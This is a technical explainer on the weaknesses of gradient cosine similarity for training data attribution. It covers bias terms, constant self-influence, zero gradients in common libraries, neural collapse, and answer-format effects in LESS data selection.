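| (1, +1) | −0.269 | 0.064 | 1 |
| (−3, −1) | −0.142 | 0.034 | 1 |
| (0.5, +1) | −0.189 | 0.045 | 1 |
| (1, −1), the first point relabelled | 0.731 | −0.174 | −1 |

The first three points all score 1, so the cosine can't rank them. Changing the label of the first point moves its score from 1 to −1, and no value in between is possible.

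The three points do have different effects, which leave-one-out retraining can measure. Adding a penalty of $0.3w^2$ to the summed training loss makes $w=1$ the best solution for these points, to four decimal places. Removing the first point then raises the test loss by 0.064, removing the second by 0.045 and removing the third by 0.039 (derivation). The dot product correctly ranks the first point highest but swaps the other two. The second point accounts for about a third of the curvature of the training objective, so removing it also makes $w$ shift further for the same change in gradient, and a first-order score does not include this effect.

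Models with many parameters have the same problem if all their feature vectors $h(x_i)$ point in the same direction. The feature cosine is then always 1, and only the residual factor remains (derivation). Features within each class can approach this state late in training, a pattern called neural collapse.

A bias alone also leaves only the residual factor. A bias is a number that the layer adds to each logit whatever the input, and the gradient with respect to the biases is the residual itself. When a layer has both weights and biases, each bias acts as a weight on an extra feature that equals 1 for every input. The factorisation still holds, with that feature included (derivation):

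$$\text{Grad-Cos}=\cos\big(r(z),r(z_i)\big)\,\frac{\langle h(x),h(x_i)\rangle+1}{\sqrt{\big(\|h(x)\|^2+1\big)\big(\|h(x_i)\|^2+1\big)}}.$$

The published derivation leaves out biases, but the models tested had them. Hanawa and colleagues list 76 parameters for their logistic regression on a dataset with 18 features and four classes, which is 72 weights and four biases.

The shorter the feature vectors, the more the shared 1 dominates. The table gives the second factor for two feature vectors of equal length.

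| Length of both feature vectors | Feature cosine 0.9 | Feature cosine 0.5 | Feature cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

When the feature vectors have length 10, the bias hardly affects the score. At length 0.1, two inputs with nothing in common score 0.990 and two very similar ones score 0.999, so even a slight difference in the residuals affects the score more than the features do.

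Biases also bring back the dependence on feature length that the cosine was supposed to remove. For a test example with features $(1,0)$, a training example with features $(10,0)$ has a feature cosine of 1, and one with features $(1,0.5)$ has 0.894. With a bias, the second factor is 0.774 for the first and 0.943 for the second, so their order reverses. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Supplementary materials for Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, prove a related result for the output gradients of a network with one output. If the last layer is linear and has a bias, the derivative with respect to that bias is 1 for every input, so two gradients have a cosine of exactly 1 only if they are identical, and the two outputs must then be equal as well.

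Biases can account for a large share of a real network's gradient, even when they are few. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles by topic. Excluding word embeddings, 102 of its 21,222 parameters were biases. The gradient lengths, weighted by learning rate and summed over the training data and checkpoints, came to 627,206 for the biases and 559,142 for the weights. Yet the biases changed much less during training, because their gradients from different examples largely cancelled out. The researchers then retrained the network without the examples that scored highest under TracIn, the gradient dot product summed over checkpoints. This lowered the output for the correct class by 0.036 on average when the score included biases and by 0.065 when it didn't. The same gradient lengths determine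 how much the biases count in a cosine over the full gradient, so leaving them out is an easy variant to try there too.

### Self-influence

A vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so under Grad-Cos every training example has a self-influence of 1, whatever the model or layers (derivation). Charpiat and colleagues state the equivalent result for networks with several outputs, that their normalised similarity matrix between an input and itself is always the identity matrix.

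Grad-Cos therefore fails one of the standard tests of attribution methods, which uses self-influence to find mislabelled examples. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues train a model on correct data, change 10% of the labels to the wrong class that the model finds most likely, and sort the training set by self-influence to see how early the wrong labels appear. Under Grad-Dot, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, which tends to be large for an example the model struggles to fit. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) still uses a version of the test, scoring 5,000 training examples and reporting the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Under Grad-Cos, every example has a self-influence of 1, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, if the evaluation splits ties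 evenly. In practice, rounding errors may break the ties, since software can return 0.9999999 for one example and 1.0000001 for another, and the examples would then be sorted by those errors.

Summing cosines over checkpoints or layers still gives every example the same score with itself. That score is the sum of the weights on the cosines, for instance the learning rates (derivation).

Normalising gradients helps with some attribution tasks but makes others fail. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) looks for training images that support a model's prediction, both with and without scaling the gradients to length 1. For a handwritten 5, the top three images included 5s in a similar style when the gradients were scaled. Without scaling, a mislabelled 5 could rank high because its gradient was long. The paper also retrieves mislabelled digits by self-influence, which relies on their gradients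 being long.

The cosine can still help find wrong labels if it compares an example with other examples. Suppose the first training point in the logistic regression above is replaced with its relabelled version, with $w=1$ as before. The relabelled point has a cosine of −1 with both other points, so its average is −1. Each of the other two has one cosine of 1 and one of −1, which average 0. The relabelled point therefore has the lowest average, even though all three cosine self-influences are 1. It also has the highest Grad-Dot self-influence, at 0.534 compared with 0.020 and 0.036 for the other two.

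*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* contains another possible way to avoid a constant score. It divides an example's self-influence by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples, and using ten examples worked best for one of its networks. The divisor presumably differs from example to example, since a shared divisor would leave the ranking unchanged. With cosine similarity, self-influence is always 1, so the result would be 1 divided by the sum of the ten highest cosines (derivation). That is about 0.1 for an example with nine close neighbours and higher for an isolated one, so it would measure how unusual an example's gradient direction is.

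### Zero gradients

If either gradient is zero, the cosine is 0/0, which is undefined. The gradient for the last layer's weights is zero when the residual or the feature vector is zero.

In exact arithmetic, a softmax or sigmoid probability never reaches 1, so the residual is never zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a sigmoid output rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, and code that computes the residual as prediction minus target gets zero for a positive example (derivation). A negative example with a logit of −17 still has a residual of about $4\times10^{-8}$, because floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. The failure can therefore affect one class long before the other. A softmax with two outputs avoids the zero residual, but the residual's direction can be wrong. At a logit difference of 17, the computed residual is $(0,\,4\times10^{-8})$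 when it should be $(-4\times10^{-8},\,4\times10^{-8})$, and the residual cosine with another example of the same class falls from 1 to 0.71.

Features can be exactly zero in networks with ReLU units, which output 0 whenever their input is negative. If an input leaves every unit of the last hidden layer inactive, the weights of the final layer get no gradient, and neither do the earlier layers unless a connection bypasses that layer. A bias in the final layer still gets a gradient equal to the residual, so the cosine over all parameters is defined but reflects little besides that bias gradient. If the output passes through a ReLU, the whole gradient can be zero, including the bias gradient. Charpiat and colleagues handle this case in their proof by noting that both gradients are zero and hence equal, although the cosine between them is undefined.

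Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can have a zero gradient for every example at once. An adapter adds the product $BA$ of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The input passes through $A$ first, and the usual initialisation makes $A$ random and sets $B$ to zero. If $G$ is the gradient the full weight matrix would have, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_A L=B^\top G,\qquad \nabla_B L=G A^\top.$$

Before training starts, $B$ is zero, so the gradient of $A$ is zero on every example (derivation). A cosine over all adapter parameters then depends only on the gradient of $B$. Averaging a separate cosine for each matrix is riskier, because half the terms are undefined. If the code returns 0 for them, every average is halved and the ranking doesn't change. If it returns NaN, the floating-point marker for an undefined number, every average becomes NaN. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small text encoder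 to reproduce gradient-based rankings, follows LESS in computing its target scores as cosines over adapter parameters. LESS itself avoids the problem by training the adapters briefly before computing any scores.

### How software handles a zero gradient

The open-source explanation library Alibi includes Grad-Cos. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.similarity.metrics* adds $10^{-7}$ to the product of the two gradient lengths before dividing, so a zero gradient scores 0 with no warning. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.similarity.grad* sorts the scores and returns the five "most similar" training examples. If the test gradient is zero, all the scores are 0 and the choice of five is arbitrary, though a user could notice the zeros in the returned scores.

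The small constant also changes scores that would be defined without it. If the gradients have lengths $a$ and $b$, the code returns the true cosine multiplied by $ab/(ab+10^{-7})$. Suppose the test gradient has length 0.01. A training example with a gradient of length $10^{-6}$ and a true cosine of 1 gets a score of 0.09, so it ranks below an example with a gradient of length 1 and a true cosine of 0.5 (derivation). When the product of the lengths is far below $10^{-7}$, the score is nearly proportional to the dot product. Examples that the model fits very well can then rank low again, which normalising is supposed to prevent.

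The constant also affects self-influence. Seldon's formula gives $\|g\|^2/(\|g\|^2+10^{-7})$ instead of 1, and this value increases with gradient length (derivation). With enough numerical precision, sorting by it reproduces the Grad-Dot ranking. Grad-Cos could therefore do well on a mislabelling test run with this code entirely because of the constant added to prevent division by zero.

Other libraries handle the division differently. The cosine function in the deep learning library PyTorch replaces any length below $10^{-8}$ with $10^{-8}$. A zero vector still scores 0, but longer vectors are unaffected, so the training example above would keep its cosine of 1. Optax, a library for the JAX framework, offers a similar minimum but sets it to zero by default, so a zero vector gives 0/0, or NaN. A NaN can do more damage than a 0 because NumPy's sort puts it after all ordinary numbers. Code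 that sorts in ascending order and reverses the result, as Alibi does, would then list zero-gradient examples as the most similar.

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, computes cosines between feature vectors. When it searches for the most similar examples, it replaces every entry of a zero feature vector with −2, evidently to rank that example last. The example's score is then −2 times the sum of the entries of the normalised test vector. If those entries are all positive or zero, as after a ReLU, their sum is at least 1, so the score is at most −2 and the example does rank last. But if the normalised test vector is $(-0.6,-0.8)$, the score is 2.8, which is higher than any real cosine (derivation). Captum would give no warning in this case, because it warns about zero vectors only when it finds a score of exactly −2.

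When a gradient is zero, a score of 0 is correct as a measure of sensitivity but may be badly wrong as a measure of contribution, for the same reason that low scores were wrong for Hammoudeh and Lowd's planted digits.

### Orthogonal features

If different inputs never have overlapping features, the feature cosine is 0 for every pair except duplicates. Without a bias, Grad-Cos on the last layer is then 0 for every training example except those with the same features as the test example (derivation). One-hot inputs, where each user or product has its own feature, are the simplest case. With two classes, the duplicates score +1 or −1 depending on their label. If a bias is added to the one-hot case, each non-duplicate scores half the residual cosine instead of 0, because one-hot vectors have length 1.

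The first layer of a language model is an embedding table, which stores a vector for each token (a word or word fragment). Looking up a token's vector is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, so the gradient is zero in every row whose token doesn't occur in the text. If the score uses only the gradient of the input embeddings, two texts with no tokens in common score exactly 0.

Yeh and colleagues nonetheless recommend this layer for computing TracIn. They point out that language models usually add the same start and end markers to every text, so any two texts share at least those. The markers' gradients pass back through all the layers above, so they reflect what the text means. In two comparisons between sentence pairs with no shared words, the markers contributed 1.15 to the score when the meanings were similar and −0.05 when they weren't.

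They also tested this on a toxic-comment classifier, searching only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment. Removing the comments with the most negative scores raised the output for the correct class by 0.026. When they left the markers and other common tokens out of the score, the rise was only 0.001. Most of the score's effect in this setting therefore came from a few tokens that nearly all texts share.

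### What including deeper layers changes

Some of these failures are specific to the last layer. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the output is $f(x)=\langle v,\phi(Ux)\rangle$, where $U$ and $v$ are weights and $\phi$ is the function each hidden unit applies. The dot product of two output gradients has a term for each layer (derivation):

$$\langle\nabla f(x),\nabla f(x_i)\rangle=\langle h(x),h(x_i)\rangle+\langle v\odot\phi'(Ux),\,v\odot\phi'(Ux_i)\rangle\,\langle x,x_i\rangle,$$

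where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term compares features, as before. The second compares the raw inputs and, for ReLU units, which hidden units the two inputs have in common. It can vary when all the features are parallel, and it can be non-zero when they are orthogonal.

Including the hidden layer also means a binary classifier's Grad-Cos no longer equals the feature cosine multiplied by a sign, although the sign factor remains at any network depth. With two classes, the loss depends only on the difference between the two logits, which acts like a binary classifier's single output (derivation).

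There is some evidence that the extra terms are useful. In the news classifier, Yeh and colleagues found that the gradients of two test examples had an average cosine of 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first. They scored training examples with TracIn on one layer at a time, leaving out biases, and retrained without the top-ranked examples. The output for the correct class fell by 0.016 with last-layer scores, 0.065 with scores from all layers and 0.077 with first-layer scores. Removing the examples scored as harmful should have raised the output, but it rose by 0.046 with scores from all layers and fell by 0.032 with last-layer scores. These scores are dot products from one small network, so the results support trying the other layers but don't show how much cosine similarity would improve.

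Including gradients from deeper layers doesn't change self-influence, which is 1 for any set of parameters with a non-zero gradient. It also doesn't help when the residual is zero, because the chain rule multiplies every layer's gradient by the residual. It can help with inactive units if they are all in one branch of the network, because other branches still supply a gradient. But if the whole last hidden layer is inactive, no gradient reaches the layers below it.

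Many practitioners freeze a large pretrained network and train only a new final layer, which leaves no deeper layers to include. Yeh and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to this setup. Seldon's code computes gradients only for trainable parameters. It warns about frozen ones, with a note that the user needn't worry if these are only statistics of the kind that normalisation layers track. For a frozen network with a new two-class output layer, the gradient cosine that the library returns is plus or minus the feature cosine, apart from the effects of the bias and the small constant in the denominator.

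## Scores that identify only the class or the answer format

A constant score is easy to spot in the raw values. A score that mostly separates the classes is harder to notice because its top-ranked examples look right. For an image the model classifies as a cat, for example, it returns other images of cats. Hanawa and colleagues recommended Grad-Cos because it returned such matches more reliably than the other scores they tried, but the algebra of the last layer explains most of that success. Language models have a similar problem, where the score mostly separates answer formats instead of classes.

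### Three tests of similarity scores

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 scores on six classification datasets. Two contain images (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two contain text (TREC, with six question types, and AGNews, with four news topics), and two contain tables of measurements (Vehicle, with four classes, and Segment, with seven). They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, plus a larger network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10. The 13 models range from 76 parameters to 2.2 million, and their training sets have between 423 and 6,000 examples. They ran each test ten times, each time with a newly trained model and 500 test examples.

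The model randomization test checks whether a score depends on what the model has learned. It computes the Spearman correlation between the rankings of training examples produced with the trained model and with a randomly initialised one. A score that doesn't use the model, such as the cosine between raw inputs, gets a correlation of 1. Grad-Cos had correlations between −0.07 and 0.04 on all 13 models. The feature cosine over all hidden layers failed, with correlations of 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment. Hanawa and colleagues counted the last-layer feature cosine as a pass, although its correlation reached 0.60 on Segment.

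The other two tests use only the top-ranked training example. In the identical class test, that example must belong to the predicted class. In the identical subclass test, the model is trained with the original classes merged into two, and the top-ranked example must belong to the test example's original class. The table gives average success rates.

| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
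|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Feature cosine, last layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Feature cosine, all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |

The two rows for feature cosine average over only the seven neural networks, because logistic regression has no hidden layers. On those seven, Grad-Cos averages 0.99 on the class test and 0.72 on the subclass test (derivation). Feature cosine over all hidden layers averages 0.74 on the subclass test, so Grad-Cos leads on that test only when its average includes logistic regression.

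### Why the class test is nearly automatic

Grad-Cos has an advantage on the class test, because it already uses the two labels that the test compares. The feature cosine uses neither.

In last-layer Grad-Cos, the residual factor is at least ½ for matching labels and at most ½ for different ones, and the gap is usually much wider than these bounds require. If the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the $C-1$ wrong classes, the residual cosine is 1 for matching labels and $-1/(C-1)$ for different ones, which is −0.11 with ten classes (derivation). ReLU features are never negative, so neither is the cosine between them. Last-layer Grad-Cos is then positive or zero for every example in the predicted class and negative or zero for the rest. It passes the test if at least one example in the predicted class shares an active feature with the test example.

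Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual factor is important in deep networks too. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they drew one training image from the same class and one from a different class, and compared the full Grad-Cos with the residual cosine alone. They concluded that the residual cosine is essential to Grad-Cos's success on the class test.

Their logistic regression on CIFAR-10, for example, classifies only 35% of test images correctly. Yet under Grad-Cos, the top-ranked training image belonged to the predicted class every time (a rate of 1.00, to two decimal places), as did the rest of the top ten. With the cosine of raw pixels, the top image belonged to the predicted class only 26% of the time. Grad-Cos therefore ranked images of the predicted class highest even when the prediction was wrong, which was about two-thirds of the time.

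Feature cosine could do just as well if it used the labels to search only the training examples in the predicted class. This would raise its success rate to 100% without changing how it compares two images (derivation). A high rate of class retrieval is therefore weak evidence that a score has found the examples behind a prediction. It is also weak evidence that one score is better than another if only one of them uses labels.

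The model randomization test doesn't rule out a label-only score either. Consider again the score that is 1 in the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, with $C$ balanced classes. If the trained and random models predict the same class, the two rankings have a correlation of 1. If they predict different classes, the correlation is $-1/(C-1)$. When the random model's predictions are unrelated to the trained model's, they agree with probability $1/C$, so the average is

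$$\frac1C\cdot1+\frac{C-1}{C}\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{C-1}\Big)=0\qquad\text{(derivation)}.$$

This assumes that each model supplies its own predicted label. The near-zero correlations for Grad-Cos on logistic regression suggest that the experiments used separate labels, because a shared label would have made the two rankings similar. A label-only score can therefore pass both the randomization test and the class test.

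### The case for minimal requirements

Hanawa and colleagues present the tests as minimal requirements for similarity-based explanation, so a score that passes may still be poor. They justify the class test by how users react to explanations. Someone told that an image is a cat because it resembles a training image of a dog will probably think the model is wrong, even when the prediction is right. Hanawa and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, which found that people tend to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make errors.

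Hanawa and colleagues defend the subclass test on the grounds that users group things differently. Some people would accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, but only an example from the same subclass will convince everyone. They merge classes at random so that the results don't favour a score that suits one grouping. A model trained on merged classes might ignore the original ones, in which case every explanation would fail, so they also plotted the hidden features. These formed fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC and vaguer ones for CIFAR-10 and AGNews.

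This defence is reasonable for explanations meant to persuade users, but it doesn't support using the same success rates to choose a method for predicting the effect of removing data. Hanawa and colleagues say that the tests cover only some aspects of whether an explanation is faithful to the model and plausible to users.

### How much the subclass test depends on labels

The subclass test is harder to pass with labels alone, because the model never receives the original labels. A score that identifies only the merged class, such as the residual cosine, can do no better than picking a random example from that class. If ten equally common classes were merged evenly into two, it would succeed 20% of the time, and with four classes it would succeed 50% of the time (derivation).

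Even so, labels can explain some of Grad-Cos's success. For two-class logistic regression, Grad-Cos is the input cosine with a sign that depends on the labels, apart from a small effect of the bias. Any gain over the input cosine in the table below therefore doesn't come from what the model has learned about subclasses.

| Logistic regression on | Merged class only (derivation) | Cosine of raw inputs | Grad-Cos |
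|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AGNews | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Vehicle | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

On MNIST, two images of the same digit have such similar pixels that almost any comparison works. On AGNews and Vehicle, discarding examples in the wrong merged class before comparing inputs should give about the same improvement as the reported gains of 0.19 and 0.17. The randomization test could not detect this because it used the original datasets, which have four to ten classes.

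Neural networks give better evidence for using the full gradient. On CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, last-layer feature cosine succeeded on 32% of test images, not far above the 20% expected from knowing only the merged class. Grad-Cos over all parameters succeeded on 54%. Last-layer Grad-Cos would have scored close to 32%, because with two classes it ranks examples in the test image's merged class the same way feature cosine does. So most of the improvement must come from the gradients of earlier layers. Earlier activations seem to be even more informative, since feature cosine over all hidden layers reached 71%.

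### Neural collapse

The last layer may identify subclasses poorly because training pushes features from the same class together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue training after they classify nearly all their training data correctly. They trained 480 models, covering three types of network and seven image datasets, and found a common pattern that they call neural collapse:

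- The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, after subtracting the average of all the features, become equally long and equally far apart. The cosine between any two is then $-1/(C-1)$, the lowest value that all pairs can share.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's centred mean.
- The network assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean.

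The consequences for Grad-Cos take only a few steps to derive. Assume that collapse is complete, that the features entering the last layer have an average of zero, and that the layer has no bias. Two training examples in the same class have a feature cosine of 1, and two in different classes have $-1/(C-1)$. Because the weight vectors have the same symmetric arrangement as the class means, every wrong class gets the same logit and hence the same probability. The errors are then symmetric, so the residual cosine is also 1 within a class and $-1/(C-1)$ between classes. Multiplying the two factors gives

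$$\text{Grad-Cos}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{same class}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{(C-1)^2} & \text{different classes}\end{cases}\qquad\text{(derivation)}.$$

With ten classes, every training example in the test example's class scores 1 and every other example scores 1/81, or about 0.012, so the score is group-only. With two classes, the score is always 1, because both factors are −1 for examples with opposite labels and their product is 1. Every training example then pushes the last layer's weights in the same direction, towards a more confident version of the same classifier.

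Scores can identify only the class even if the test example has not collapsed. If all training examples in a class have the same features and the same residual direction, they all have the same cosine with any given test gradient, so the scores for that test example take at most $C$ different values, one per class (derivation). This matters because earlier studies disagree about whether collapse extends to test data, as Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) note in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*

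The assumption of an average of zero matters more. Papyan and colleagues subtract the overall mean to describe the geometry, but the last layer receives the features without this subtraction, and those are what enter the gradient. Let $\kappa$ be the squared length of the overall mean divided by the squared length of a centred class mean, and suppose that the overall mean is perpendicular to the centred class means. This holds when the uncentred class means are equally long. The score between classes becomes

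$$-\frac{1}{C-1}\cdot\frac{\kappa-\frac{1}{C-1}}{\kappa+1}\qquad\text{(derivation)},$$

while the score within a class is still 1.

| Size of the overall mean ($\kappa$) | Score between classes, $C=2$ | Score between classes, $C=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centred) | 1 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.049 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.086 |

The cosine between two ReLU feature vectors can't be negative, so with two classes $\kappa$ must be at least 1 and the score between classes can't be positive. A typical two-class ReLU network would therefore have a group-only score under full collapse, not a constant one. A bias in the last layer has the same effect as a larger overall mean. A constant score of 1 requires a bias that is absent or has little effect, and features that average close to zero, for instance because the last hidden layer has no ReLU.

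### Structure that survives within a class

Real networks don't collapse completely, and the cosine can rank examples by very small differences. Yang and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences contain useful information. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 image network on the five merged labels until it showed neural collapse. They then used a clustering algorithm to split the features of each merged class in two and trained a linear classifier on the ten groups. This classifier was over 93% accurate on the ten original classes, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The two groups in a merged class were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

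A within-class ranking based on the last layer can therefore be informative even when the scores are nearly tied, but this depends on the network and the classes. Yang and colleagues saw the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. When they trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar classes, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, as did crabs and lobsters, although buses and trains were distinct from bicycles. Separating similar subclasses is presumably closer to what an attribution method does when it ranks one crab above another.

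Ranking nearly tied scores also requires enough numerical precision. If two feature vectors differ in direction by 0.01 radians, their cosine is 0.99995. Both common 16-bit formats round this to 1, so storing the cosines in 16 bits can turn a useful ranking into a tie (derivation). Including earlier layers in the gradient may help more than increasing precision, because neural collapse concerns the features that enter the last layer.

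### Why language models are different

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token it might produce next. Wu and Papyan (2024) explain in *Linguistic Collapse* why it shouldn't collapse in the ideal way. There are usually far more tokens than feature dimensions, so the class means can't all be equally far apart. Some tokens are much more common than others, and the same text can continue in several ways. In TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, over half the sequences start with "Once upon a time", but only about three-quarters of these continue with a comma. Finally, developers usually stop training after a few epochs, long before the model predicts every token correctly.

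Wu and Papyan trained language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on this dataset, with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 feature dimensions. Larger models and longer training brought partial collapse. Features that preceded the same token varied less, and the class means spread out more evenly.

Another reason the derivation above doesn't carry over to a whole answer is that an answer usually has several tokens, so its gradient is an average over many predictions, with no single class label. Answers can still fall into groups, depending on whether they are letters, yes or no, or longer text.

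### Separating format from content

Benchmarks tend to use one answer format each, so two examples that test the same kind of knowledge often look alike as well. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates the two by writing the same questions in different formats. The researchers took five benchmarks covering general knowledge (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and predicting the output of code (CRUXEval). They rewrote each in seven answer formats, which they group into three classes:

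- binary judgments, with answers True/False or Yes/No;
- a choice of four options, labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d;
- structured output, in the data format JSON.

The experiment used 35 datasets with 64 examples each. For every example, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens. They excluded the embedding and unembedding matrices so that shared vocabulary would not drive the similarity, and compressed the rest of the gradient to 16,384 numbers. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples, one from each dataset.

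The raw average is hard to compare across datasets, because the gradients in some datasets are noisier than in others. The researchers model each normalised gradient as a direction shared by its dataset plus independent noise. If $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples in dataset $A$, and $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average between datasets $A$ and $B$, the cosine between the two shared directions is

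$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}.$$

They call this the disattenuated cosine. For example, if the average cosine is 0.1 within each dataset and 0.04 between the two datasets, the disattenuated cosine is 0.4. It can therefore be much higher than the cosine between two typical examples.

| What the two datasets share | Disattenuated cosine |
|---|---|
| Format class, but not benchmark | About 0.4 |
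| Benchmark, but not format class | About 0 |
| Neither | −0.001 on average |

On average, a mathematics question with options A–D resembled a science question with options more than it resembled a mathematics question answered in JSON. This pattern appeared in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It was already present in the earliest pretraining checkpoints and remained after instruction tuning.

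Shared answer tokens could explain part of this. Even if we leave out the output table's gradient, the error still passes back through the table, so the gradients of the layers below can depend on which tokens the answer contains. But examples with A–D answers still aligned with examples with 1–4 answers, although the tokens differ, which suggests that the gradients also reflect choosing among options.

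These are averages over whole datasets, but attribution ranks single examples. When the same questions appear in two formats, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs consist of a question and its rewritten version. High similarity in just those pairs would hardly change the average, so the study doesn't rule out that a question's gradient is especially similar to the gradient of its rewritten version.

### What LESS selects

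The same study also examined the fine-tuning data that LESS selected, using the lists that Xia and colleagues released. The pool had 270,679 examples, and LESS selected the top 5% for each of three target benchmarks. The researchers sorted the answers by format with a set of rules, which agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. They divided each format's share of the selected data by its share of the pool. Since LESS keeps 5% of the pool, multiplying this ratio by 5% gives the percentage of that format's examples that LESS kept.

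| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Selected share ÷ pool share | Proportion of that format kept (derivation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 3.7 | 18.5% |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 2.4 | 12% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 1.9 | 9.5% |

The BBH ratio depends on how the examples are labelled. One dataset consists of written-out reasoning, but the rules label only 6% of its examples as reasoning. Counting all of them as reasoning lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.7. In every case, though, the target's own format was the most over-represented of the three formats.

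When LESS selected the top 5% of the pool for MMLU, it left out more than four-fifths of the examples whose answers are option letters. These examples make up only 0.9% of the pool, so all of them would have fitted, and a score based purely on format would have kept far more of them. They made up about 3% of the selection (derivation). Format clearly affects the selection, but LESS also distinguishes between examples in the same format.

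A preference for the target's format is not necessarily a fault. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* acknowledges that data in the same format often improves benchmark scores. It disputes the explanation that LESS finds examples of the right skill, but not the measured gains. The preference becomes a problem when someone interprets the selected examples as the ones that taught the model to reason, or when the examples with relevant content are in another format.

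### The case that gradients capture skills

Xia and colleagues make the opposite claim, that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" to find data that requires the same kind of reasoning. Part of their evidence is that Llama-2-7B scored higher when fine-tuned on data selected by LESS than on data selected by BM25, which matches words. The difference was 2.6 points on MMLU, 3.5 on TydiQA and 1.7 on BBH. LESS also beat selection by last-layer feature similarity, which did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. But BM25 doesn't compare answer formats, so a method that matched format well could beat it too. Comparing LESS with a random selection that has the same mix of formats would test the claim more directly.

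The best-known example from Xia and colleagues has the same difficulty. The target is a Bengali question about a history passage, asking when Bengal was divided. BM25 and feature similarity both return Bengali texts with unrelated tasks, one filling in a missing word and the other classifying hate speech. LESS returns an English question about a passage on quantum computers. Xia and colleagues point out that it requires the same skill, finding an answer in a text. But the answers to the two questions are "1905" and "1998", so they also share a format, a bare year. They also observe that for BBH, LESS mostly selects from a dataset with written-out reasoning, which they find natural because BBH requires such answers.

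*GradientSpace* (2025) compares the cosine of adapter gradients with the cosine of input embeddings for 500 pairs of sentences and finds that the two correlate poorly. The gradients could reflect skills or format, since neither has to follow the meaning of the input. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) uses influence functions and finds that examples from the same domain score highest, but that harder math problems also help with code. That link between domains is harder to attribute to format, although influence functions involve more than a gradient cosine.

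*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that influence scores can reflect a shared skill. The study scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual questions, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that influenced one question about the slope of a line tended to influence others with different numbers. For most pairs of factual questions, the scores were uncorrelated. The 100 highest-scoring documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Shared format is unlikely to explain these high scores, because a JavaScript function looks very different from a worked answer in prose.

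Ruis and colleagues also tested for superficial similarity, using control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The scores for these were mostly uncorrelated. After looking at individual pairs, they attributed most of the correlation between reasoning questions to the procedure and some to the formatting of the steps.

These results don't apply directly to Grad-Cos on fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions with an approximate inverse Hessian, which reweights the directions in the gradient. Their documents were also ordinary text, in which every token contributes to the loss. In fine-tuning, the loss usually covers only the answer, so the gradient for a one-letter answer comes from very few tokens, and the answer's format may well matter more. Both findings could be right for the data and method each study used.

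The format study contains evidence that content matters when the format is the same. Two samples from the same benchmark in the same format have a disattenuated cosine of 1 by construction. For different benchmarks that share a format class, it is about 0.4, or an angle of 66 degrees between the shared directions (derivation). Something specific to each benchmark must account for the difference. It could be the skill, the topic, the question length or how the researchers generated the wrong options. Deciding between these would require questions that share a format and a topic but call for different kinds of reasoning.

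## Scores that are nearly equal for every example

Gradient cosine similarity can also give every training example nearly the same score. The scores are all close to 1 if the gradients point in nearly the same direction, and all close to 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another. The examples can still be ranked, but the ranking depends on small differences that noise and rounding can outweigh.

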